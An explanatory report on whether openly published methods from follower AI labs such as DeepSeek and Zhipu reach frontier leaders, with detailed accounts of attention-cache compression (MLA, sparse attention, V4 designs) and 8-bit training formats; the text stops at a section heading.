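# Does openly published research from follower AI labs flow back to the frontier leaders?

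## Followers, leaders and what each of them publishes

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most capable models and keep most of their methods secret. The follower labs are a larger group, many of them Chinese, whose best models trail those of these frontier leaders. Several followers have published detailed papers on how they designed and trained their models, and have often released the models themselves for anyone to download. Flow-back occurs when a leader adopts a technique that a follower published. It is hard to establish whether this happens, and how much it matters, because the leaders seldom describe what they do.

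The question bears on an old worry in AI safety, that a single company might find a powerful method, keep it private and pull far ahead before rivals or governments could respond. How likely that is depends partly on how methods spread between labs. If most useful ideas reach every serious lab within months, one lab's private discovery adds little to what they all share, and that lab is less likely to jump suddenly ahead of the others. All the labs might still jump ahead together, which is a different problem. If the important ideas stay inside the labs that had them, the same discovery could give one lab a lead that the others never close.

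Useful methods may quickly become available to every serious lab (the "shared pool" view), or each leading lab may stay ahead through methods that others lack (the "ladder of private leads" view).

A shared pool of methods would not make the labs equal, because a model's ability depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose a leader has ten units of computing power and a follower has one, and the follower invents a technique that doubles efficiency. While the follower keeps the technique private, the leader's advantage shrinks from tenfold to fivefold. Once the follower publishes it and the leader adopts it, the advantage is tenfold again, and both labs have doubled their effective compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes the general point that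 a technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in computing power unchanged. So even if methods flowed freely, the leaders could keep a large and lasting lead because they have more chips.

### Who leads and who follows

The tenfold gap is realistic. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The other followers that matter most here are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Meta also counts as a follower for the years when it released its Llama models openly, before it began turning towards closed ones.

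The capability gap is smaller than the spending gap suggests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it in days, using models whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka could compare only public releases, and notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

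The ranking also depends on the index. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored it 55, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and three below Claude Opus 5.5. "Follower" is therefore a rough label for where a lab usually stands, and a lab that usually trails can still be first with a particular idea.

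### How the models work

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

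In the attention step, the model computes three vectors for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. For example, to continue "the cat that chased the dogs" with "was" rather than "were", the model has to give enough weight to "cat". The model runs many such comparisons in parallel, in separate heads that each have their own queries, keys and values.

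A model writes one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as it writes, so it stores them in the KV cache. For every token, the cache holds one key and one value for each head in each layer (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*). In a model with 60 layers and 128 heads, where each key or value is 128 numbers long, that comes to about two million numbers per token, or 3.9 megabytes at the usual 16 bits per number. A text of 100,000 tokens would need nearly 400 gigabytes. The model rereads the cache for every new token, so a smaller cache makes answers faster and cheaper. Much follower research has gone into shrinking it.

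Feed-forward networks hold most of a large model's parameters. In a mixture of experts (MoE), a layer contains many of these networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have far more parameters than it uses at any one step.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations these stages take. Pretraining takes six operations per token for each parameter in use, according to a rule of thumb from OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws.

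### Reports, weights and code

A follower can disclose its work through a technical report, through weights and through code, and a rival learns something different from each.

The technical report is the lab's own paper on how it designed and trained a model. It is the only one of the three that regularly gives reasons for the lab's choices, and the only one with results from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one component to see what it contributed. Epoch AI finds that AI labs use most of their computing budget for experiments and a smaller share for final training runs. A competitor that reads which ideas worked at scale, and how much they helped, can therefore skip some of its own experiments.

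DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model shows how much a lab can disclose. According to Wang and Kantarcioglu, DeepSeek described its compressed form of attention, how it arranged the model's experts, how it scheduled work across chips, and which calculations it did and did not run in the low-precision FP8 number format. It also gave the amount of training text, 14.8 trillion tokens, and the chip time used, 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 processors.

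An outsider can use those figures to estimate the training computation and how fast each chip ran. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, uses 37 billion parameters per token. At six operations per parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing that by the chip-hours gives roughly 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, which any rival's engineers can compare with their own rate. Epoch AI estimates R1's total at 4 × 10²⁴. Its estimate for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 was competing with, is ten times as high, but is only a "speculative guesstimate" that depends on an assumption about which model OpenAI started from.

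Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 also gives the model's dimensions, the amount of training text and the computing power used. But the model had a more conventional design, a transformer without mixture-of-experts layers, so the report offered rivals fewer new techniques.

Even a detailed report leaves things out. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one, and reported an improvement. Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that the extra predictions lengthen training and that DeepSeek's ablation doesn't account for the added time. Readers can therefore tell that the technique helps, but not whether the same computing time would have helped more elsewhere.

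Published weights reveal a model's architecture exactly, down to the number of experts and the shape of the attention step, because nobody can run the model without knowing its structure. A rival can also measure the model's speed and quality itself instead of trusting the lab's charts. The training data, reward signals and failed attempts remain hidden. A rival can train its own model on the published model's answers, which is called distillation, and this can be very effective for a weaker lab. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's outputs, the result scored 94.3% on a mathematics test where R1 itself scored 97.3%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. A leader has less reason to copy the answers of a model weaker than its own, but it can use the weights to confirm that a design works at a given size, and those sizes are no longer small. *Have Chinese AI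 Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4.

Published code matters most when an idea is easy to explain but takes months to implement well, as with DualPipe, the scheduling method DeepSeek used for V3. DualPipe splits the work so finely that nearly all communication between chips happens while they are calculating, but it requires two copies of the model's parameters in memory. Wang and Kantarcioglu report that other researchers later found the part that needs the second copy unnecessary and showed how to remove it. A lab that adopted the technique late could therefore start with a better version than the one DeepSeek had used.

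Labs do not always use the three channels together. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, observed that Moonshot announced the model with a launch post and no technical report, and promised the weights for November 4. TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) that the weights had appeared on Hugging Face as promised. A competitor could learn from the post that Moonshot had used much more computing power for reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, and had reworked its training software so that the extra computing power kept improving results. The weights would not reveal how Moonshot did this, which was the valuable part. Because calling a model "open" reveals little about which methods have become public, Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, directs readers to work that treats openness as a gradient.

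### What the leaders leave out

The leaders also publish at length, but mostly about safety and performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but its section on training takes up less than one. Anthropic describes the data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", together with public and private datasets and text that other models generated. It mentions removing duplicates, describes how its web crawler behaves, and says that later training aligned the model with the values in its published constitution. The section does not give the parameter count, architecture, number of tokens or amount of computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in this part of the card for the next version, which followed in November. *Behold Mythos!*, an article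 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, had already listed architecture and training methods as undisclosed for the earlier Mythos 5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is even briefer on the subject. Its training section has one sentence on filtered, diverse data and a short paragraph on reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to reason before it answers. OpenAI does not name the algorithm there.

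The leaders disclose a few details elsewhere. OpenAI said that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, but readers can't calculate the training compute without knowing how long the run lasted. In a summary of training content for the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI ticked the box for more than one million hours of audio, a category with no upper limit. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* identifies the hardware as Google's own TPU chips. These details would not help a competitor build anything or let an outsider recognize a follower's technique inside the model.

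A system card is a safety document, so it isn't meant to explain how to build the model. The leaders also publish research papers, and occasionally models and code, where borrowed techniques are easier to see. But they disclose far less about their best models than the followers do about theirs. This affects all the evidence on flow-back, because the leaders' use of the followers' well-documented techniques mostly has to be inferred.

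### What would count as flow-back

Another difficulty is that much of what followers publish started with the leaders. Google researchers introduced the transformer and, in 2019, proposed multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values. In the 128-head model described above, this would cut the cache to a 128th of its size, with some loss of quality. DeepSeek developed its compressed attention to try to get the saving without the loss. Google also published influential work on mixtures of experts, and OpenAI published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepSeek later simplified into GRPO. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

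The mixture of experts shows what a follower can add to a design it inherits. In the older design, the router sent each token to one or two large experts. DeepSeek split each expert into smaller ones and had the router pick proportionally more of them, which kept the amount of calculation the same but allowed many more combinations. Choosing two of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing eight of the 64 allows more than four billion. DeepSeek also changed how the load is balanced. Left alone, a router tends to favor a few experts while the rest go undertrained. The standard remedy, which Google's researchers had used, was to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but Wang and Kantarcioglu explain that this penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek's training software instead makes small adjustments to the score the router uses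 to rank each expert, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused. These adjustments affect only which experts are chosen. A leader's use of small experts with DeepSeek's balancing method may therefore be a sign of flow-back, but its use of a mixture of experts alone is not.

Flow-back that matters for the contest between pool and ladder has to meet four conditions:

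1. The follower published the method first.
2. The leader did not already have it.
3. The leader adopted it.
4. Adoption improved the leader's models.

Publication dates usually show who published first, if one is strict about what was new, but it is much harder to know whether the leader already had the method. A lab that publishes nothing about its architecture may have used a technique for a year before a follower described it. Two labs with the same chips and bottlenecks can also find the same solution independently.

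Adoption is easiest to show when a leader releases weights or code, but leaders rarely release their best work. Even if a leader's later model uses a published method, the leader may not have learned it from the paper. Researchers change employers and talk to one another, and Epoch AI lists both among the ways knowledge passes between labs in either direction.

A technique that helps a lab short of chips may do little for a leader that has plenty. Epoch AI suggests that labs with less computing power have more reason to risk unusual methods that save it, while a frontier lab, for which a failed training run costs many times more, may prefer the methods it knows. Some innovations bring larger gains as training grows, so a leader could benefit more from a follower's paper than the follower did. A method that only reduces the computing power needed to generate answers can also help the leader,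 if it uses the freed processors for training or experiments.

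## Published experiments on shrinking attention memory

The best-documented research from follower labs on making answers cheaper concerns the KV cache. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it has made the cache 437 times smaller per token since its first generation of models. Any lab that serves long conversations to many people could use a reduction like that, if the smaller cache does not make the model worse and the lab does not already have something as good.

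### Why the cache limits long conversations

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so the chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. When the model writes, the chip has to fetch the conversation's whole cache for each new token, and it does only a few calculations with each number. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that memory access then becomes the main bottleneck, even on chips capable of hundreds of trillions of operations per second. Serving many users at once reduces how often the chip has to read the model's parameters per user, because every conversation uses the same ones. It helps much less with the cache, since each conversation has its own.

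Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, stores 516 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens fills about 52 gigabytes, and hardware that reads three terabytes per second needs 17 milliseconds to read it for each new token, which alone would limit this user to fewer than 60 tokens per second. Spreading the cache over more chips shortens the wait, but those chips then have less memory and time for other users.

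### Sharing keys and values between heads

The older way to shrink the cache is to store fewer keys and values. With *n* heads and *d* numbers in each key and value, standard multi-head attention (MHA) stores 2*dn* numbers per token in each layer. Multi-query attention (MQA), in which all the heads share one key and value, stores only 2*d*. In 2023, Google researchers followed MQA with a compromise, grouped-query attention (GQA), in which the heads are split into *g* groups that each share one key and value, for a total of 2*dg* numbers. Llama 3.1 405B uses GQA with eight groups.

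Heads that share a key still have their own queries, but they all compare those queries with the same description of the earlier token. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces quality. Raschka (2025), in a survey of open model designs, cites tests in the original GQA paper and Meta's Llama 2 paper in which GQA performed about as well as full attention. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) says that both GQA and MQA lower quality because they remove parameters from the model.

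### How latent attention works

In 2024, DeepSeek instead used multi-head latent attention (MLA) in its V2 model. MLA compresses the information in all the keys and values into one short vector, and the model caches only that vector and a small positional key.

Let *h* be the vector that enters the attention step for one token. In V3 it has 7,168 numbers. The model multiplies it by a down-projection matrix *D* to get a latent vector of 512 numbers:

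*c* = *Dh*

For each head *i*, two up-projection matrices turn the latent vector into a key and a value of 128 numbers each:

*kᵢ* = *Aᵢc* and *vᵢ* = *Bᵢc*

Training adjusts *D*, *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ* together with the rest of the model, so that the compression keeps whatever helps prediction. The model can rebuild all 128 keys and 128 values from *c*, so it doesn't need to store them.

Rebuilding them for every earlier token at every step would waste much of the time that the smaller cache saves. DeepSeek avoids this by changing the order of the multiplications. The score between a new query *qᵢ* and an earlier token's key is

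*qᵢ*ᵀ(*Aᵢc*) = (*Aᵢ*ᵀ*qᵢ*)ᵀ*c*

On the left, the model applies *Aᵢ* to every stored vector, while on the right it applies *Aᵢ*ᵀ once, to the new query, and compares the result directly with the stored vectors. The model computes the query by multiplying by a fixed matrix, so engineers can merge that matrix with *Aᵢ*ᵀ in advance.

The same trick works for the values. If *aⱼ* is the weight that the head gives to earlier token *j*, the head's output is

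Σ *aⱼBᵢcⱼ* = *Bᵢ* Σ *aⱼcⱼ*

The model can therefore add up the latent vectors and apply *Bᵢ* once at the end, and *Bᵢ* can be merged with the output matrix that comes next. The model never has to compute the full keys and values while generating text. All the heads read the same stored vector, as in MQA, but each has its own 512-number query and can draw different information from it.

Word order complicates this. Many models, including DeepSeek's, use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's query and key through angles that depend on the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between two tokens and becomes *qᵢ*ᵀ*RAᵢc*, where the rotation *R* is different for each distance. Wang and Kantarcioglu show that *R* blocks the merger because it sits between the query and *Aᵢ*, so no single merged query works for all the earlier tokens and the model would have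 to go back to rebuilding keys. *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (2025) adds that rotating the cached latent vector would not solve the problem, because the projections would no longer merge perfectly.

DeepSeek solved this by keeping position information out of the compressed latent vector. The model computes a second, much smaller key of 64 numbers directly from *h*, rotates it and stores it beside the latent vector. All the heads share this positional key, but each has its own query for it. The final score is the sum of a content term from the latent vector and a position term from the small key.

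### What the cache holds

V3 thus stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, its 61 layers store 70,272 bytes per token, which matches the 70 kilobytes that Zhao and colleagues report. The table shows how much a model of V3's shape, with 128 heads of dimension 128, would store under each design.

| Attention design | Numbers per token per layer | Kilobytes per token, 61 layers, 16-bit |
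|---|---|---|
| Multi-head (MHA) | 32,768 | 3,998 |
| Grouped-query (GQA), 8 groups | 2,048 | 250 |
| Latent (MLA) | 576 | 70 |
| Multi-query (MQA) | 256 | 31 |

MLA's cache is 57 times smaller than full attention's. MQA's would be even smaller, so the case for MLA depends on whether it gives better answers than MQA.

Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes, 7.3 times as much as V3, but MLA explains only part of that gap. Llama stores 2,048 numbers per layer, 3.6 times as many as V3. The remaining factor of two comes from Llama's 126 layers, about twice as many as V3 has. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, another GQA model in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, needs 328 kilobytes.

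MLA's small cache requires extra arithmetic. When V3 generates text, each head compares vectors of 576 numbers, while a typical GQA head compares vectors of 128. The extra arithmetic adds little time when the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory, but on other hardware, or with short conversations, it can become the bottleneck. During training the model does expand the full keys and values, so MLA then uses about as much computation in attention as MHA, according to *Compressed Convolutional Attention*.

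### DeepSeek's own evidence

For V2, DeepSeek ran controlled comparisons of models trained with different attention designs. According to Raschka, GQA did worse than full attention in these ablations and MLA did better. Raschka would also have liked a comparison of MLA's and GQA's cache sizes, which a lab already using GQA would want most.

It is odd that MLA should beat full attention, because compressing the keys and values into a narrow vector can only remove information. Wang and Kantarcioglu suspect that the separate positional key explains the gain, and point out that DeepSeek reported no ablation of that key. If they are right, part of MLA's advantage does not come from compression, and a lab could get that part without shrinking its cache. DeepSeek later made a more modest claim, describing MLA's performance in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) as "comparable to" that of standard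 attention.

The most widely circulated numbers came from a looser comparison, between DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek 67B. The Decoder's *DeepSeek-V2 is a Chinese flagship open source Mixture-of-Experts model* reported that V2 cost 42.5% less to train, had a 93.3% smaller cache and generated text up to 5.76 times as fast. But the two models differ in much more than attention. V2 uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token, while the older model uses all 67 billion. Most of the saving in training must come from this mixture of experts, since MLA hardly reduces the computation needed for training.

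Even the 93.3% cache reduction seems to come from more than MLA. DeepSeek's 437-fold reduction to 890 bytes implies that its first-generation model stored about 389 kilobytes per token. V2's latent vector has the same proportions as V3's, which suggests a cache of about 70 kilobytes, or 82% less than 389. Storing each number in about six bits instead of 16 would make up the difference. All of these changes contributed to the higher generation speed.

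### Tests by other researchers

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest outside test, in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*. They trained models on the same 98 billion tokens of educational web text, adjusting the size of the feed-forward networks so that each model had 2.9 billion parameters. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Averaged over seven collections of text, it was 13.727 for MLA, 13.860 for full attention, 14.139 for GQA and 14.306 for MQA. MLA also led these three on common-sense questions, with 58.75% correct against 57.89% for GQA. The results match DeepSeek's ordering, including MLA's surprising advantage over full attention.

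MLA's lead over GQA is less stable than it looks. Liu and colleagues added a gate, a small component that scales the output of each attention step, to several designs. All of them improved, but GQA improved most. Its score fell to 13.806 and MLA's to 13.642, which removed more than half of MLA's lead without enlarging the cache. The models were tiny by current standards and trained on passages of only 2,048 tokens, so these results are weak evidence of quality in the very long conversations for which labs want a small cache.

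Liu and colleagues ran these tests to introduce a rival design, MLRA-4, which beat MLA. It addresses a practical weakness in MLA. A large model usually runs on several chips, and with GQA each chip can hold the keys and values for its own share of the heads. MLA has one latent vector that every head needs, so when chips divide the heads of one conversation between them, each chip has to read all 576 numbers. MLRA-4 splits the latent vector into four parts of 128 numbers. Each of four chips runs attention on one part for all the heads, and the model adds up the results. Each chip reads 192 numbers, including the positional key.

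MLRA-4 scored 13.672 and generated text 2.8 times as fast as MLA in long conversations. The difference in quality is small enough that another training run might reverse it, but the speed advantage follows from the design. Operators of MLA models can avoid the repeated reading by giving each chip different conversations, but this requires keeping a copy of the attention parameters on every chip. MLRA-4 still served more tokens per second than MLA set up this way. Another variant, *EG-MLA* (2025), has a cache 59.9% smaller than MLA's, and its reported performance is comparable or better.

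The follower lab Zhipu AI got a less favourable result when it tested MLA for the model described in *GLM-5* (2026). At first, MLA did worse than GQA with eight groups. It scored 48.9 to GQA's 53.3 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 33.5 to GQA's 38.5 on the programming test HumanEval. Zhipu traced the problem to its optimiser, Muon, which rescales each matrix of parameter updates as a whole. MLA's up-projection matrices contain the parameters of many heads. Zhipu split them so that Muon handled each head separately, which raised MLA's scores to 51.8 on BBH and 36.7 on HumanEval.

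Zhipu concluded that the repaired MLA matched GQA. It still trailed on three of the four tests, but by small margins and with a cache 28% the size of GQA's. *TransMLA* (2025) proves that MLA can express more than GQA with the same cache size, because GQA copies each stored key to several heads, and copying is one simple kind of up-projection. But a more flexible design can still do worse if the training method suits it badly, as Zhipu's trouble illustrates.

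Zhipu also used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which kept training compute the same and reduced the compute needed to generate text. DeepSeek had chosen the number of heads in V3 to suit Nvidia's H800 chip, and on other hardware the long comparisons take too much arithmetic. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses the same head-by-head version of the Muon optimiser for queries and keys as Zhipu. DeepSeek may have adopted this fix from Zhipu or found it independently, and it cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as further evidence that it helps.

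### Reading only the tokens that matter

MLA makes each stored entry smaller, but the model still reads an entry for every earlier token. In 2025, DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) with V3.2 to skip most of these entries. A small component called the lightning indexer estimates which earlier tokens are relevant, and the main attention step reads only those tokens' entries.

The indexer works like a cheap version of attention. It has its own short queries and keys, and it gives each earlier token *s* the score

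*I*(*s*) = Σ *wₕ* · ReLU(*qₕ* · *kₛ*)

where the sum runs over the indexer's heads, *wₕ* is a weight that depends on the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model keeps the tokens with the highest scores, up to a fixed number. The indexer still has to scan the whole conversation, but its vectors are short and can use low precision. The main attention step, which does much more work per token, no longer grows with the length of the text. DSA saves reading and arithmetic rather than storage. The model has to keep every token in case a later one needs it, and the indexer's keys make the cache slightly larger.

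A lab can add DSA to a finished model. It first trains the indexer alone, with the rest of the model frozen, and then trains both together. DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens for this in V3.2. Zhipu repeated the procedure on GLM-5, using only 20 billion tokens in the second stage, and compared the result with the same model using ordinary MLA at a length of 128,000 tokens. On one test of finding several hidden facts, both versions scored 100. On another, DSA scored 97.0 and MLA 95.5. DSA was ahead on questions about a passage (86.0 against 79.7) and behind on questions that require combining several passages (63.0 against 66.3). Zhipu estimates that DSA cuts the computation for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in long texts.

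This controlled test of DeepSeek's idea by another company is more informative than DeepSeek's savings figures alone. *GLM-5* goes too far, though, in calling DSA "lossless by construction". The model keeps every token, but if the indexer ranks a relevant one too low, the attention step leaves it out. In a smaller experiment, Zhipu trained only the indexer of its GLM-4.7-Flash model, and the score on a long-text benchmark fell from 79.2 to 71.4 at 128,000 tokens. Training the whole model with the indexer on 150 billion tokens recovered all but 0.35 points of the loss. How close DSA comes to full attention therefore depends on how well the lab trains it.

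### Compressing across tokens and layers

DeepSeek worked on cache size again in V4. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* dates the model's attention design to April 2026. MLA shortens each token's entry, while V4 merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. V4's layers alternate between two merging methods, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

In compressed sparse attention (CSA), the model produces one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a learned weighted average of eight tokens, so adjacent entries overlap. An indexer like the one in DSA then selects the 512 most relevant entries in the smaller V4-Flash and 1,024 in V4-Pro. In heavily compressed attention (HCA), the model produces one entry for every 128 tokens and attends to all the entries. A million tokens become 250,000 entries in a CSA layer and about 7,800 in an HCA layer. Each entry has 512 numbers that serve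 as both key and value.

Averaging loses detail, and a token cannot use the merged entry for its own block, because that entry would include later tokens. DeepSeek therefore also lets every layer read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. These take up the same amount of memory however long the conversation gets.

The resulting cache for V4-Flash takes an estimated 3,450 bytes or so per token, a twentieth of what V3 needs. DeepSeek stores 64 of the 512 numbers in each entry in 16 bits and the others in eight, so an entry takes 576 bytes. A CSA layer spreads each entry over four tokens and adds a small indexer key, for a total of about 160 bytes per token. An HCA layer needs less than five bytes per token. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 layers of V4-Flash that select entries (CSA) and 20 that compress 128 tokens into one entry (HCA).

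DeepSeek reports that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. DeepSeek also puts the cache at about 2% of that of a common GQA design, which agrees with the estimate above. These figures are reliable measures of computation and memory use, because anyone can calculate them from the published design, but they are weaker evidence about quality. Before fine-tuning, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, but DeepSeek had also changed the optimiser, the connections between layers and the training data. Compression may have made the model slightly worse while the other changes more than made up for it.

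V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, takes the remaining step of sharing the cache between layers. Only four of its layers store their own compressed entries, compared with 41 in V4-Flash, and the other layers reuse those entries. Some of the reusing layers run the indexer again to select entries, and the rest use an earlier layer's selection. Three of the four storing layers merge every two tokens into one entry, and the fourth keeps one entry per token, so the model stores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token.

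DeepSeek also reduced most of the cache to four bits per number. Each entry takes 288 bytes, including the scaling factors this format needs, and its indexer key takes another 68, for a total of 356 bytes. At 2.5 entries per token, that comes to 890 bytes per token, exactly the figure DeepSeek reports and about a quarter of V4-Flash's. A 100,000-token conversation therefore needs 89 megabytes, compared with seven gigabytes for V3.

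The model also reduces the work of processing prompts. The upper 20 of its 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the 20th layer, so most of a prompt only has to pass through the lower half. For conversations that users may resume, DeepSeek keeps a copy of the cache on disk. This copy is about an eighth the size of V4-Flash's, because the compressed entries take up a quarter of the space they did and DeepSeek no longer stores the uncompressed entries for recent tokens, which used to fill nearly half the copy. Rebuilding those entries exactly would require running the last 5,120 tokens through the model again, but DeepSeek runs only the last 128 and accepts an approximation.

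DeepSeek describes the loss of quality from four-bit storage as marginal and the loss from the approximate rebuilding as negligible. It also reports that V4.1-Flash performs much better than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache. That comparison doesn't show that the compression is harmless, because the new model has almost twice as many parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. The strongest sign of DeepSeek's confidence in the design is that it runs its own commercial service on it, and DeepSeek (2026) linked the more efficient architecture to lower prices.

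### What it takes to copy these designs

A rival can try MLA without training a new model. Because copying keys between heads is a special case of up-projection, a lab can rewrite any GQA layer as an MLA layer with the same cache size and continue training from there. *Towards Economical Inference*, which presents a method for converting existing models to MLA, appeared in February 2025, two months after the V3 report. Adding DSA also takes little training. Zhipu used 20 billion tokens for the second stage, less than a tenth of a percent of GLM-5's 28.5 trillion. DeepSeek has also released software for the hardest engineering, including FlashMLA, which runs latent attention efficiently on Nvidia chips, and working code for V4's attention.

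So the methods work outside DeepSeek, and a competent team can reproduce them for much less than they cost to develop. The experiments cannot show that a frontier leader did so, or that the leaders lacked an equally small cache before DeepSeek published. Some of the ideas would be poor evidence of borrowing from DeepSeek even if a leader disclosed using them. DeepSeek credits the two-part layout of V4.1-Flash to YOCO, a 2024 design, and cites several earlier papers on sharing caches between layers. The lightning indexer and MLA's combination of one latent vector with a separate positional key are much more distinctive.

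How much a leader would gain from MLA depends on the attention method it already used. *MLAfication* (2026) compares the speed of a GQA model with that of a version converted to MLA, using prompts and answers of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The converted model produced 1.03 to 1.55 times as many tokens per second as the original, while keeping GQA and switching to the 8-bit FP8 format produced 1.09 to 1.50 times as many. A leader that already used GQA with an 8-bit cache would therefore have had much less reason to adopt MLA than one using full attention, for which the saving was 57-fold. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes of cache per token. A GQA model with the same 40 layers, eight groups and an 8-bit cache would need about 82 kilobytes, 92 times as much. Unless the leaders have developed similar compression themselves, they have more to gain from DeepSeek's 2026 reports than they had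 from MLA.

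## Published experiments on low-precision training

A smaller cache mostly reduces the cost of producing answers. To reduce the cost of training, DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which Nvidia's recent chips can do about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and these numbers take up half the memory. But a model learns through a huge number of small corrections, and 8-bit numbers are so imprecise that rounding can erase many of them.

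### What 8-bit numbers lose

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a few bits give an exponent, and the rest, the mantissa, give the digits. More exponent bits let a format represent a wider range of sizes, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring values.

The usual 16-bit format for training, BF16, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Nvidia, Arm and Intel, proposed two versions of an 8-bit format, FP8. It recommended E4M3, with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, for a model's weights and activations (the vectors that pass between layers). It recommended E5M2, which has more range but less precision, for gradients, the numbers that determine how training changes each weight.

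| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Nearest value to π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.140625 |
| E5M2 (8-bit) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 3 |
| E4M3 (8-bit) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 3.25 |
| E2M1 (4-bit) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Within each format's normal range, rounding to BF16 changes a number by at most 0.4%, and rounding to E4M3 by up to 6%. These errors do less harm than their size suggests because each result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and roundings up and down mostly cancel out. Harm comes from errors that always go in the same direction and from values so small that they round to zero.

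The smallest positive number in E4M3 is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002, and many numbers in training are smaller. The software therefore multiplies them by a scale before rounding and divides by it afterwards. Micikevicius and colleagues set the scale so that the largest entry of a tensor (an array of numbers, such as one weight matrix) lands near the top of the range. They also found that each tensor needs its own scale, because no common setting worked for every tensor when they converted a 1.3-billion-parameter model to E4M3, including the connections that carry results past each layer. With the standard range, perplexity was 12.59 instead of 10.19.

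With one scale per tensor, an outlier can still cause small entries to round to zero. Suppose a tensor contains one entry of 4,480 and another of 0.005. To bring the first down to 448, the software has to divide everything by ten. The second becomes 0.0005, less than half the smallest positive E4M3 value, so it rounds to zero, as does every other entry smaller than about 0.01. Dividing the tensor into blocks with separate scales limits this loss to the outlier's block. If the 0.005 is in a different block whose largest entry is 2, the software can multiply that block by 224, which turns 2 into 448 and 0.005 into 1.12. The nearest E4M3 value is 1.125, and dividing by 224 gives back 0.00502.

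### The DeepSeek-V3 recipe

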